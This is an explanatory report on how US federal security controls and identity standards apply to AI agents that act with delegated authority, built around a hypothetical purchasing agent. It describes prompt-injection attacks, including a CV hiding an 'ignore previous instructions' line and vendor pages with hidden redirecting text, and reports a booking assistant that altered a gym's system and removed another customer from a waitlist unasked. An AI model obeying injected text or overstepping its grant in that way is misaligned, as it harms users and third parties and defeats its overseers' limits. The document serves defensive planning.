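# Security controls for AI systems and the delegation of limited authority to software agents

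## What it means to give authority to a software agent

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human supervision. Given a goal, such as booking a class or renewing a subscription, it works out the steps and takes them, usually by sending requests to systems that belong to someone else. It gets access to those systems from a person or organization that already has it. Delegating authority to an agent means deciding which part of that access the agent may use, for what task and for how long, and giving the other systems a way to check those limits.

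Most of the methods for giving authority to a software agent come from decades of earlier work on identifying people and programs over a network and limiting what each may do. For these basic tasks, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online login, treats an agent like any other client application. The paper argues that existing standards work well inside one organization while the user is present, but may fall short when an agent crosses between organizations, works unattended or serves several people at once.

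Advice specific to agents is recent, and much of the US federal material is voluntary or still in draft. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), for example, is voluntary guidance written jointly by six security agencies from five countries. One of the six, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), released it on May 1.

Federal documents from the past few months call the same technology "Super Intelligence." An executive order of September 29, 2026 requires executive departments and agencies to use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in non-statutory documents, but it keeps the existing legal definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). On October 20, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) renamed its project to adapt its catalog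 of safeguards to AI, which is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST did not change its earlier publications, so both names are in circulation.

### Chatbots, scripts and agents

A chatbot produces text, and a person reads it and decides what to do. An agent connects the same kind of model to other software, so its output can trigger a payment or delete a file. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent as combining the model with tools, outside data sources, a memory and some way of planning. Some agents can also start other agents to handle parts of a job.

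Ordinary automation also acts, but it follows steps that someone wrote in advance. A script that renews a subscription every December does the same thing each year, and its author can read the code to see what it will do. An agent chooses its steps while it runs, and may choose different ones for the same request a week later.

That freedom caused trouble in an Australian gym's booking system. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted the case of an AI assistant whose user wanted it to reserve classes. The assistant changed the system so that it could book further ahead than the gym's rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. The directorate classed the behavior as specification gaming, meaning that the agent achieved the stated goal in a way that went against what the user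 wanted, and did not attribute the incident to an outside attacker.

Instructions to an agent are also less precise than instructions to older software. When someone clicks a button marked "Renew", the click shows fairly clearly what that person wanted. An agent may instead receive a forwarded email thread, or a scanned invoice with a spoken comment, and has to infer both the task and how much authority it has been given. South sees this ambiguity as a main reason agents need new ways of handling permission.

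To do its work, an agent also reads many web pages, incoming emails and attachments written by strangers. A misleading page may cause a chatbot to give a bad answer, which a person can still ignore, but an agent may act on the page before anyone checks.

Agents' speed makes them harder to control. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, describes agents as making "instantaneous decisions" as conditions change. Asking a person to approve every step would restore control in principle, but South expects users to face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex. So most of the limits have to be set before the agent starts, in a form that other software can enforce without the person's attention.

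### The basic terms

If Maria is ill and sends her neighbor Tom to collect her parcel from the post office, Maria is the principal, the person or organization whose authority someone else is using. The clerk compares Tom's face with his identity card. This is authentication, which means checking that someone or something is who or what it claims to be. The clerk must also decide whether Tom may take Maria's parcel. This is authorization, which means deciding what an authenticated person or program may do. Tom can prove his identity and still not be authorized to take the parcel.

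Tom therefore carries a note from Maria. It names him, gives the parcel number, lets him pay up to $10 in customs duty and expires on Friday. The note is a grant, which is a record of what a principal allows an agent to do, with which resources, within what limits and until when. The grant's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers, in this case collecting one parcel and paying the duty on it. Maria's registered letters are outside the scope even if they are on the same shelf.

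Now suppose the parcel is in a locker and Maria forwards Tom the pickup code. The code works like an access token, a digital credential that a program presents to a service to show what it is allowed to do. The locker opens for anyone who types in the code, and many access tokens also work for whoever holds them, which makes them convenient and worth stealing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers get hold of agents' keys and tokens when organizations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them badly.

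Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access needed for the task. Maria follows this principle if she sends the pickup code, but not if she hands over her house keys and bank card because that is simpler. Organizations quite often grant similarly excessive access. The joint guidance mentions a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs to see only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

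The principle of least privilege is hard to apply to agents because nobody knows beforehand exactly which steps an agent will take, or therefore exactly which access it will need. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) pose this as an open question to the public in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the draft concept paper for a planned NIST project.

### The confused deputy

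A disaster can happen even when every permission is in order. The classic account is *The Confused Deputy*, a short paper by the operating-system designer Norm Hardy (1988). It tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler translates the code programmers write into a form a machine can run.

The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Tymshare's staff wanted it to record statistics there on which features of the programming language customers used, so they gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Customers who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned this name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing,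 the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. According to Hardy, the compiler was running with authority from two sources, the customer who had started it and the staff who had given it the extra permission, and it could not separate them or indicate which one it was using.

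The obvious fixes work poorly. The compiler could refuse every file name in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate reasons to send output there. It could refuse BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to keep the list of forbidden names up to date. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong when someone gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. The engineers added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but then found applications that needed more than two.

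Hardy preferred to use a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that one. Someone without the right to change the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it. Hardy had a commercial interest in this answer, since his company built an operating system on capabilities. But his diagnosis doesn't depend on that remedy, and security engineers still use "confused deputy" for any program that someone with less authority can steer into misusing its own.

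### Prompt injection

An AI agent is in the same position as the compiler, but it may also mistake text it reads for instructions from its user. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting system that asks a language model to score applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one piece of text, so it may treat the hidden line as part of the request. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system beyond being able to submit a CV.

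Like the file name at Tymshare, the CV is data that comes from someone with little authority and redirects a program that has more.

Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, the older attack named in the article's title, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no such separation, because a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to give priority to its real instructions, mark off untrusted passages or scan for known attacks. David C expects these measures to make attacks less likely, but thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the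 way programmers can eliminate SQL injection, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

This argument rests on how present models work, so a different kind of model could overturn it. How often attacks succeed already varies a good deal with the model and the type of attack, but nothing so far suggests that the problem has gone away. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

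David C's practical rule is that if a model reads text from outsiders and can call tools, its designers should consider the damage an outsider could do with direct access to those tools. Better filtering of the text helps somewhat, but the most important limits are in ordinary software outside the model, which can block a payment even if the agent has been persuaded to attempt it.

### Dana's two renewals

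In a hypothetical case, Dana, a purchasing officer at a US federal agency, has an AI agent renew two software subscriptions from vendors she names. The agent may spend up to $4,000 on each subscription and $7,000 in total, and it has 48 hours to complete the renewals.

Two renewals at $4,000 each would respect the individual limit but together exceed the $7,000 total. If the first costs $3,800, only $3,200 remains for the second, and neither vendor has any reason to know what the other charged. The agent will also have to read the vendors' quotes and renewal pages. One of those pages might contain a line of white text stating that the agency has already agreed to a three-year plan, or that payments now go to a different account. Whoever wrote that text could then direct how the agent uses Dana's authority to spend, just as a user could direct how the compiler used its permission to write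 in SYSX.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

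The same agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It is debatable whether spending public money can ever qualify. Dana's agent clearly would not qualify if it had unrestricted access to the agency's purchasing system. The case is arguable only because she set the vendors, amounts and deadline.

Those limits work only if the systems that receive the agent's requests, such as the agency's purchasing system or a vendor's online shop, can apply them. For South, the central question is whether this agent may take this action for this principal at this time. For Dana's errand, it helps to split that into five questions.

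1. Who is the person? Anyone with Dana's password can log in as Dana. The receiving system needs some reason to believe that the account belongs to a real purchasing officer and that she is the one who set the agent going.

2. Which agent is this? Agents often act under their user's own login, and then the records show Dana's name against everything. If a strange order turns up, nobody can tell from those records whether she placed it or the agent did.

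3. What did she allow? The answer has to be in a form that software can test. "Keep our subscriptions going" gives a purchasing system nothing to compare an order with, whereas two vendors, two amounts, a total and a deadline do.

4. Is it still allowed? The 48 hours may be over, or Dana may have changed her mind after the first hour. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission checks stored earlier, and an attacker who has compromised one of its components uses them to reach account functions that should need a fresh check for every request.

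5. Does this action fit? An order for $3,900 from the right vendor on the first day can pass every check so far and still be for the wrong product. The joint guidance has a starker case, in which an agent that installs software updates has broad rights to change files. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and, while it is at it, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions cover both, and the record of who has been through the firewall is gone.

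## Selecting security controls under the US federal frameworks

Federal agencies use two NIST publications to choose safeguards for their systems. SP 800-53 is a catalog of these safeguards, called controls, such as access limits and audit logs. SP 800-37 describes the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step procedure for picking controls, putting them in place and keeping them working. NIST wrote both for information systems of every kind and has not finished its guidance on applying them to AI agents, so an agency that wants to use an agent today has to do much of the adapting itself.

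### Who has to follow the rules

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information in proportion to the harm a breach could do. The duty extends to systems that contractors run for the agency. Two binding NIST standards set out the steps. FIPS 199 requires an agency to rate each system by possible harm, and FIPS 200 requires it to select controls from SP 800-53 that match the rating.

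The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, tells agencies what to report. The latest annual instructions on OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to June 24, 2026, are the *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025). They exclude national security systems, which follow a separate committee's rules but draw on the same catalog of controls.

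The catalog is voluntary for everyone else. A private company whose agent renews the same two subscriptions can ignore it unless a federal contract imposes some of its requirements.

OMB has issued rules for AI that apply in addition to FISMA. The White House (2025) announced two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 sets its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI. According to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, this means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them for harm and train the people involved, or stop using them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Some had, others had moved uses out of the high-impact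 category, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the policy's emphasis on rights through the Biden administration's version to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and from there to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. It did not start as a security policy. Dana's agent probably falls outside its strict part, because a software order, though legally binding, hardly affects anyone's rights or safety. The strict part may also be narrower than it sounds. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably stays out of it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). FISMA has no such exemption, so Dana's agency still has to rate the purchasing system and protect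 it.

That August advice also suggests that M-25-21 is still in use, and OMB's list shows no replacement for either April memorandum. M-25-22 requires contracts that let an agency regularly monitor and evaluate an AI system, according to the National Law Review. M-26-04, from December 2025, addresses political bias in language models rather than security. It lapses on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The General Services Administration buys on behalf of many agencies, and its own AI contract language has been in effect since October 19, 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Two more memoranda from 2026 deal with security but are not specific to AI. M-26-05 covers software and hardware, and M-26-14 requires agencies to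 write new logging plans, which Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) describes as a more risk-based approach.

On June 2, 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Secretary of War and the national security systems committee 30 days to prioritize the cyber defense of their systems, and gave CISA the same time to issue binding directives for civilian systems. The order's framework for companies that develop the most capable models is voluntary, and the White House ruled out reading it as a licensing requirement. A presidential memorandum the same month directed national security agencies to guard frontier models and the data centers that run them against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The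 defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 also required a security policy for the Pentagon's own AI systems.

An agency can meet all of these requirements and still have no official list of controls for a software agent that spends money. It has to compile its own from the general catalog.

### The seven steps, applied to a purchasing system

In the first step, prepare, the agency names the people who will answer for the risk and draws a boundary around the system. The boundary takes some thought for an agent because the model often runs on a vendor's computers, while the software that connects it to tools runs at the agency. The agency must also place the agent's stored memory and credentials inside or outside the boundary. Suppose Dana's agency counts the connecting software, the memory and the credentials as part of its purchasing system and treats the model as an outside service.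 The agency can then control the model only through the contract and by choosing what it sends to the model and which outputs it accepts.

The second step is to categorize the system. FIPS 199 requires the agency to rate three kinds of loss separately. Confidentiality is lost when unauthorized people read information, integrity when someone wrongly alters or destroys it, and availability when the people who need it cannot access it. The impact of each loss is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious (a significant financial loss, for example), and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

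Dana's purchasing system holds bank account numbers and vendors' quotes, which their competitors would like to see. A leak could do serious harm, so confidentiality gets a moderate rating. Integrity is also rated moderate, because someone who changed the account numbers could redirect public money. A two-day outage would only delay some purchases, so availability is rated low.

$$SC = \{(\text{confidentiality, moderate}),\ (\text{integrity, moderate}),\ (\text{availability, low})\}$$

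Under FIPS 200 the highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system, so this one is moderate.

The $7,000 that Dana's agent may spend barely affects that result, because the rating covers every purchase that goes through the system, and an agent with too much access could damage any of them. The agent's permissions should reflect the small size of the errand, but the system's rating should not, because a low rating would weaken the controls that enforce those permissions.

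Next the agency selects a baseline, a ready-made starting set of controls for a low, moderate or high system. The moderate baseline has a little under 300 entries, counting both controls and "enhancements", the numbered additions that strengthen a control. The agency then tailors the set by dropping what doesn't apply, adding what is missing and filling in the blanks that NIST left. For example, RA-5, the vulnerability scanning control, has a blank for how often to scan. For an AI system, NIST (2026) has proposed scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organization chooses according to risk.

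In the implement step, staff put the controls in place and write down how each one works, and in the assess step an assessor checks whether they work. A senior official then reads the assessor's findings in the authorize step and either accepts the remaining risk in writing or refuses to let the system run. The official can find out fairly exactly what an ordinary purchasing system does, but if the system includes an agent, authorizing it means accepting the risk of actions that nobody can list in advance.

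The last step, monitor, continues for as long as the system runs. A vendor may replace the model behind a service while the agency's settings stay the same, and the agent may then handle the same quote differently. An agency that tracks only its own changes would miss the replacement, so its contract should require the vendor to give notice of model changes.

### Which controls carry over

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) provides customizable controls against threats ranging from hostile attacks and human error to natural disasters. The controls fall into 20 families, each with a two-letter code such as AC for access control or SR for supply chain risk management.

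Many of NIST's security controls apply to agents without any change of wording. AC-3 requires a system to enforce the authorizations that the organization has approved, whether the request comes from a person, a script or an agent. AC-6, the control for least privilege, already covers "processes acting on behalf of users", and AU-10, on proving who did what, has a similar phrase. NIST had ordinary programs in mind, but the wording fits agents quite well.

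A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves. The file that stores them needs the same encryption and access limits as any other valuable file. But someone without access to the file can sometimes work out part of the model, or of its training data, by sending the model enough questions. SC-7(10), a control enhancement meant to stop data leaving a system, therefore needs new guidance for AI. NIST proposes testing whether an attacker can introduce data into the model that later helps extract more data.

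Training data needs similar treatment, because tampering with it changes the model without changing any code. CM-2 requires organizations to record a system's approved configuration, and NIST would include the data pipelines and the model's settings. CM-4 requires them to analyze a change before making it, and NIST warns that a minor configuration change could significantly alter how a model behaves.

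For agents, three controls need the most new text. AC-4 governs where information may flow. Conventional enforcement can label a file or block a connection, but an agent may read two vendors' quotes into one body of text, and whatever it writes next may contain information from either. The agency therefore has to enforce the rule at the point where messages leave the agent. CM-7 requires organizations to disable functions that a system doesn't need, which does little good if one of the agent's tools can run any command. IA-9 requires services and applications to identify themselves before they communicate. To apply it to an agent, an agency has to decide whether the agent is still the same one after its model, instructions or tools change.

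IA-12, identity proofing, requires an agency to check a person's identity documents, at the identity assurance levels NIST defines in SP 800-63-4. The control applies to Dana but not to the agent, which has no such documents.

The moderate baseline also lacks IA-9, which is in none of the three baselines, and AU-10, which is only in the high one. An agency could implement the whole moderate baseline and still be unable to tell whether Dana or her agent placed an order, so it has to add both controls itself.

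The table lists ten controls for Dana's purchasing system. NIST has not published a version of these controls for agents, so the right-hand column is one reasonable interpretation.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What it requires for Dana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, Access Enforcement | Yes | The purchasing system refuses an order above $4,000, from a third vendor or after the 48 hours. It also adds up the agent's orders, so that they stay within $7,000. |
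| AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement | Yes | The agent can send a vendor that vendor's own order, but not the other vendor's prices. |
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Yes | The agent can create orders. It cannot add a vendor, change a bank account or approve an order. |
| AU-10, Non-repudiation | No (high only) | Records that nobody can plausibly dispute show whether Dana or the agent placed an order. |
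| CM-4, Impact Analyses | Yes | Staff work out the likely effects before they change the model, its instructions or its tools. |
| CM-7, Least Functionality | Yes | The agent has tools for reading quotes and creating orders, and none for running arbitrary commands. |
| IA-9, Service Identification and Authentication | No | The agent proves which agent it is, with its own credential, before the purchasing system accepts a request. |
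| IA-12, Identity Proofing | Yes | The agency has checked that Dana's account belongs to a real employee. The agent has nothing to show. |
| SC-7, Boundary Protection | Yes | The agent's traffic passes through a gateway that lets it reach the model, the purchasing system and the two vendors' sites. |
| SR-4, Provenance | No | The agency records where the model and each tool came from, and which version it is using. |

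AC-3 may take the most work of these controls, although it looks the simplest. Access rules usually apply to one request at a time, but the $7,000 limit depends on what the agent has already spent. The SR-4 row addresses the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario in which an attacker gets into a procurement agent through a minor tool. A record of the tool's origin wouldn't stop that attack, but it would help staff find every agent that uses the tool.

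An order for the wrong product, from the right vendor at $3,900, would comply with all ten.

### The overlays that NIST is writing

An overlay is a set of controls that someone has already tailored for one kind of system or use. NIST wants to provide overlays for AI so that each agency deploying an agent does not have to do this tailoring itself. On August 14, 2025, it published a concept paper for a series of them, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The concept paper, as quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), names model integrity, the security of training data and misuse as risks distinct from those of traditional software.

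NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* invited the public to comment and to join the drafting discussions. The project has five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies from past data
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
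- security controls for the developers of AI

Dana's errand falls under the single-agent case unless her agent delegates work to other agents. According to ExecutiveGov, the concept paper gives a more modest example of an agent, an office assistant that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows.

In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay for a workshop, along with a plan for the series. The series starts with an overview, NISTIR 8605, followed by volumes on predictive AI (A), generative AI (B), developers (C) and agents (D). Volume D covers both agent cases. NIST planned to issue the overview and volume A as public drafts by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. NIST had originally aimed to release a draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, so it was already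 behind schedule when it released the plan.

The outline covers eleven sample controls and enhancements, and it is the best evidence so far of how much NIST thinks AI changes. NIST adds explanatory discussion to all eleven, and for RA-5 it also fills in the frequency that the control leaves blank, but it adds no new requirements. Six of the eleven are outside the moderate baseline, which the outline assumes an organization has already put in place. So for predictive AI, at least, NIST expects to meet most of the need by selecting more of the existing controls and explaining them better. It has asked reviewers to point out gaps, though, including any that need new controls.

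Dana's agency could use some of this now. The discussion of AC-6 applies least privilege to "non-human identities", such as AI agents, and suggests that organizations give separate, unshared identities to the services that run and monitor a model. It also says to expect the permissions of anything acting on a person's behalf to change over the system's life.

Other parts of the outline would transfer badly to agents. It lists another 48 controls and enhancements for possible inclusion, but neither list has any entries from the identification and authentication family. That makes sense for predictive AI, because a model that forecasts when a pump will fail rarely needs to log in anywhere, but an agent has to log in to do nearly everything. For SI-3(8), an enhancement about detecting unauthorized commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection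 attacks are identified". This is reasonable advice for sensor readings. But an agency that copied it into its plan for an agent that reads vendors' web pages would be relying on a filter that can't work, because, as David C objects, language models have no dependable line between data and commands.

The volumes are late. As of December 2, 2026, NIST's project page had the January outline but no draft of any volume. Because the agent volume comes last, agencies will probably not have it for much of 2027. It will be guidance, and NIST says organizations may adopt "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as suit them.

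The project's name did change in October, and NIST now shortens it to COSIS. The "Super Intelligence" order that prompted the change also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

In SP 800-53, "SI" is the code for the System and Information Integrity family, which includes SI-4, the control for monitoring a system, whether or not the system uses AI. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) uses the same abbreviation differently. It defines an "SI control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions, without instruction, that get around its operator's limits. A security officer used to SP 800-53 could easily take the phrase to mean that a control in the SI family had failed, so it is safer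 for an agency's own documents to write out "AI" or the full name of the family.

### The documents around the overlays

Suppose one of Dana's vendors hides a line in its quote telling the agent to order a three-year plan. Several NIST documents are relevant to that attack.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), known as AI 100-2, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life cycle when they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Under this taxonomy, the hidden line is an indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker doesn't interact with the model directly. NIST builds the overlays by matching the attacks in the taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, and each sample entry in the January outline lists by number the attacks it is meant to counter.

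On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, SP 2400-102, which focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. Comments are open until December 18. For now, the draft (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) may well be more useful to Dana's agency than anything in the overlay project. Staff can go through the attacks on agents one by one and check which of their controls would apply. The January outline refers to the 2025 edition, so the overlay drafters will presumably have to redo some matching.

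SP 800-218A is for people who build models. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security and describes good practices for protecting them. It extends NIST's general guide to secure software development, and NIST wants to map the practices in SP 800-218A to SP 800-53 controls if resources allow. Dana's agency doesn't train models, but it can ask its model vendor whether the vendor follows SP 800-218A.

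The Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) is for managers deciding where to put money and attention. It applies the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's voluntary list of security outcomes for organizations of any kind, to three concerns: securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and withstanding attacks that use AI. NIST presented a preliminary draft together with the overlays at the January 2026 workshop. DHInsights describes the profile as more strategic and the overlays as focused on implementation. An agency might use the profile to decide to secure its AI agents first this year, but it would still need SP 800-53 to determine what to configure.

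Only SP 800-53 binds Dana's agency, through FIPS 200.

### Does the catalog assume predictable software?

NIST's argument for extending the SP 800-53 catalog to AI is largely practical. AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks and depend on their security. Many organizations already use SP 800-53 and have staff who can plan and assess its controls. NIST argues that the same controls can manage AI risk by methods similar to those used for other software, with modifications where AI is different. A separate rulebook would require agencies to protect the same servers under two sets of requirements. It would also take years to write, since the overlays are already late even though they start from existing controls.

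Critics can challenge the phrase "any type of software." Much of the catalog relies on keeping a system in a known state and watching for departures from it. Staff record the approved configuration, analyze each change, test the result and investigate anything unusual. This works if an unchanged system keeps behaving as it did in testing. An agent with the same model, instructions and tools may take different steps on different days, and what it reads can divert it from its task without any change that staff would record under CM-2 or analyze under CM-4.

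SI-10(3), "Predictable Behavior", is one of the 48 further candidates in the January outline, and it shows the difficulty. Under it, organizations verify that a system behaves predictably and as documented when it receives invalid input. A temperature of minus 4,000 degrees is plainly invalid input for a maintenance model, but the hidden line in the vendor's quote is ordinary, well-formed English that no validity test would reject.

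NIST accepts part of this criticism. NIST, NSA and CISA build on existing cybersecurity guidance in their October practices for training and evaluating advanced agents, but they attribute the new problems mainly to the newest systems being agentic and skilled at hacking.

SP 800-53 already covers people whose behavior can't be fully predicted. Employees misread instructions, get tricked by strangers and sometimes steal, so the catalog has agencies limit what each employee can access, divide sensitive jobs between two people and keep records. These controls don't depend on predicting what anyone will do. AC-3 (access enforcement) and SC-7 (boundary protection) work the same way on an agent. A purchasing system that rejects orders above $4,000 will reject an agent's order for $12,000, regardless of the model's reasoning or any hidden text it has read.

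The comparison with employees has limits. Employees have reasons to be careful that an agent lacks, since they might lose their jobs or go to prison. An agent can also make hundreds of mistakes in the time a colleague would take to notice one. Years of experience with purchasing officers give an agency some idea of how often they make mistakes, but this is harder to learn about an agent because the vendor may replace its model every few months.

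NIST's catalog separates functionality, meaning how strong a safeguard is, from assurance, meaning how much confidence anyone can have in it. This distinction helps settle how much of the objection stands. For controls outside the model, such as AC-3, AC-6 and SC-7, functionality and assurance are both strong, because ordinary software enforces the controls and an assessor can test it in the usual way. Assurance is weak for controls that depend on the agent's own behavior, because a hundred correct test orders are weaker evidence about the next order than they would be for a script.

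Extending the catalog therefore seems better, as long as agencies don't accept a finished checklist in place of evidence about the agent. In Dana's agency, the official who authorizes the system should ask what the agent could do if it followed a stranger's instructions for the whole 48 hours. If the controls in the table work, it could waste up to $7,000 with two vendors the agency already knows and pass on whatever it had been able to read. The official can weigh that loss, but if the agent were also authorized to change bank details, no amount of testing the model would make the risk acceptable.

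## Establishing the identity of the person who delegates

A grant is no more trustworthy than the login used to create it. If a thief steals Dana's login and authorizes an agent to spend up to $7,000 with two vendors over 48 hours, the purchasing system cannot distinguish that grant from one Dana created. Later checks on the agent won't reveal the fraud if the agent stays within those limits, because they compare its actions with the grant.

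Some invented numbers show what this means for a whole agency. Suppose its staff create 50,000 grants a year and 1 in 1,000 comes from an impostor:

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 50 \text{ false grants a year}$$

If the agency acts on 50 false grants and each allows at most $7,000 in spending, it could lose up to $350,000. Cutting the limit to $700 would reduce the possible loss to $35,000, but the agency would still act on 50 false grants, and each could expose whatever the agent can read. To reduce the number of false grants, the agency has to verify people's identities more reliably.

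An organization also has to know how impostors gain access. Suppose impostors make 50 grants of authority. Of these, 10 come from people who opened an account in someone else's name, 35 from people who took over a real account, and 5 from people who fooled a system that accepts another system's logins. Flawless identity checks on new accounts would still leave 40 false grants.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4, treats these failures separately. The base volume (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga et al., 2025) defines three scales with three levels each: the identity assurance level (IAL) for checking who someone is, the authentication assurance level (AAL) for the login, and the federation assurance level (FAL) for passing a login on to another system. The guidelines are voluntary for companies and state governments, and national security systems are exempt. Dana's agency has to follow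 them because IA-12, the identity proofing control in its baseline, relies on the identity levels.

### Checking who someone is

Identity proofing links an account to a real person. The proofing volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) divides it into three steps:

1. Resolution. The applicant supplies documents and details, such as a name, a date of birth and a government identifier, until the provider can single out one person.
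2. Validation. The provider checks that the documents are genuine and that the details match a reliable source, such as a state's driver's license records.
3. Verification. The provider checks that the documents belong to the applicant, for example by comparing faces.

If Dana's cousin finds her driver's license and applies in her name, resolution and validation will both succeed, and only verification can catch the fraud. If the application succeeds, the provider opens the account and sends a notice to an address it has validated, so the real Dana may find out about the account.

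NIST grades documents and other evidence of identity as fair, strong or superior. A mobile phone account can count as fair. Strong evidence needs a photo or other biometric, and its issuer must be under regular public oversight. Superior evidence also has a digital signature from the issuer, who must have enrolled the person in a session with staff present. Criminals can often buy the answers to quiz questions about things like a person's previous address, and NIST forbids providers from using such questions to verify anyone.

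At IAL1 the provider confirms that the claimed identity exists and takes some steps to connect it to the applicant. This is meant to stop automated mass enrollment and the use of invented identities. IAL2 requires more evidence and stricter checks, which should stop basic forgeries and the use of stolen documents. An applicant can reach either level online without dealing with staff. For IAL3 the applicant must go to a site the provider controls, deal directly with a trained agent (in the same room or through a kiosk) and give at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint.

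Remote proofing is vulnerable to forged faces because the provider doesn't control the applicant's phone or computer. An applicant can hold a photo or mask up to the camera. In an injection attack, software replaces the camera's picture with generated video, so there may be no physical trace of a fake to detect. A live video call is better than an automated check, but software can also change a face and voice during a call.

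The 2025 edition added controls for injection attacks and forged media. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a letter to NIST, the digital identity software company SpruceID concludes from testing by NIST and the Department of Homeland Security that detecting fakes is not enough without risk-based controls and continuous monitoring. The letter gives no success rates for attacks, so it doesn't show how much protection remote IAL2 has lost. Injecting video is much harder at an on-site session because the provider owns the camera, which is a good reason to require IAL3 for the most powerful accounts.

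### Checking who is logging in

Proofing happens once, but the person must authenticate at every login by showing that they control the password, device or card registered to the account. Temoshok and colleagues recognize three kinds of proof, called factors: something you know, something you have and something you are. A password plus a PIN is still one factor, because both are things you know. A fingerprint isn't secret, so it counts as a factor only when used with a physical device.

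Authentication Assurance Level 1 (AAL1) requires one authentication factor. AAL2 requires two different factors, and the service must offer a phishing-resistant option, though users may choose another. AAL3 requires phishing resistance and a cryptographic key that cannot be copied off its device.

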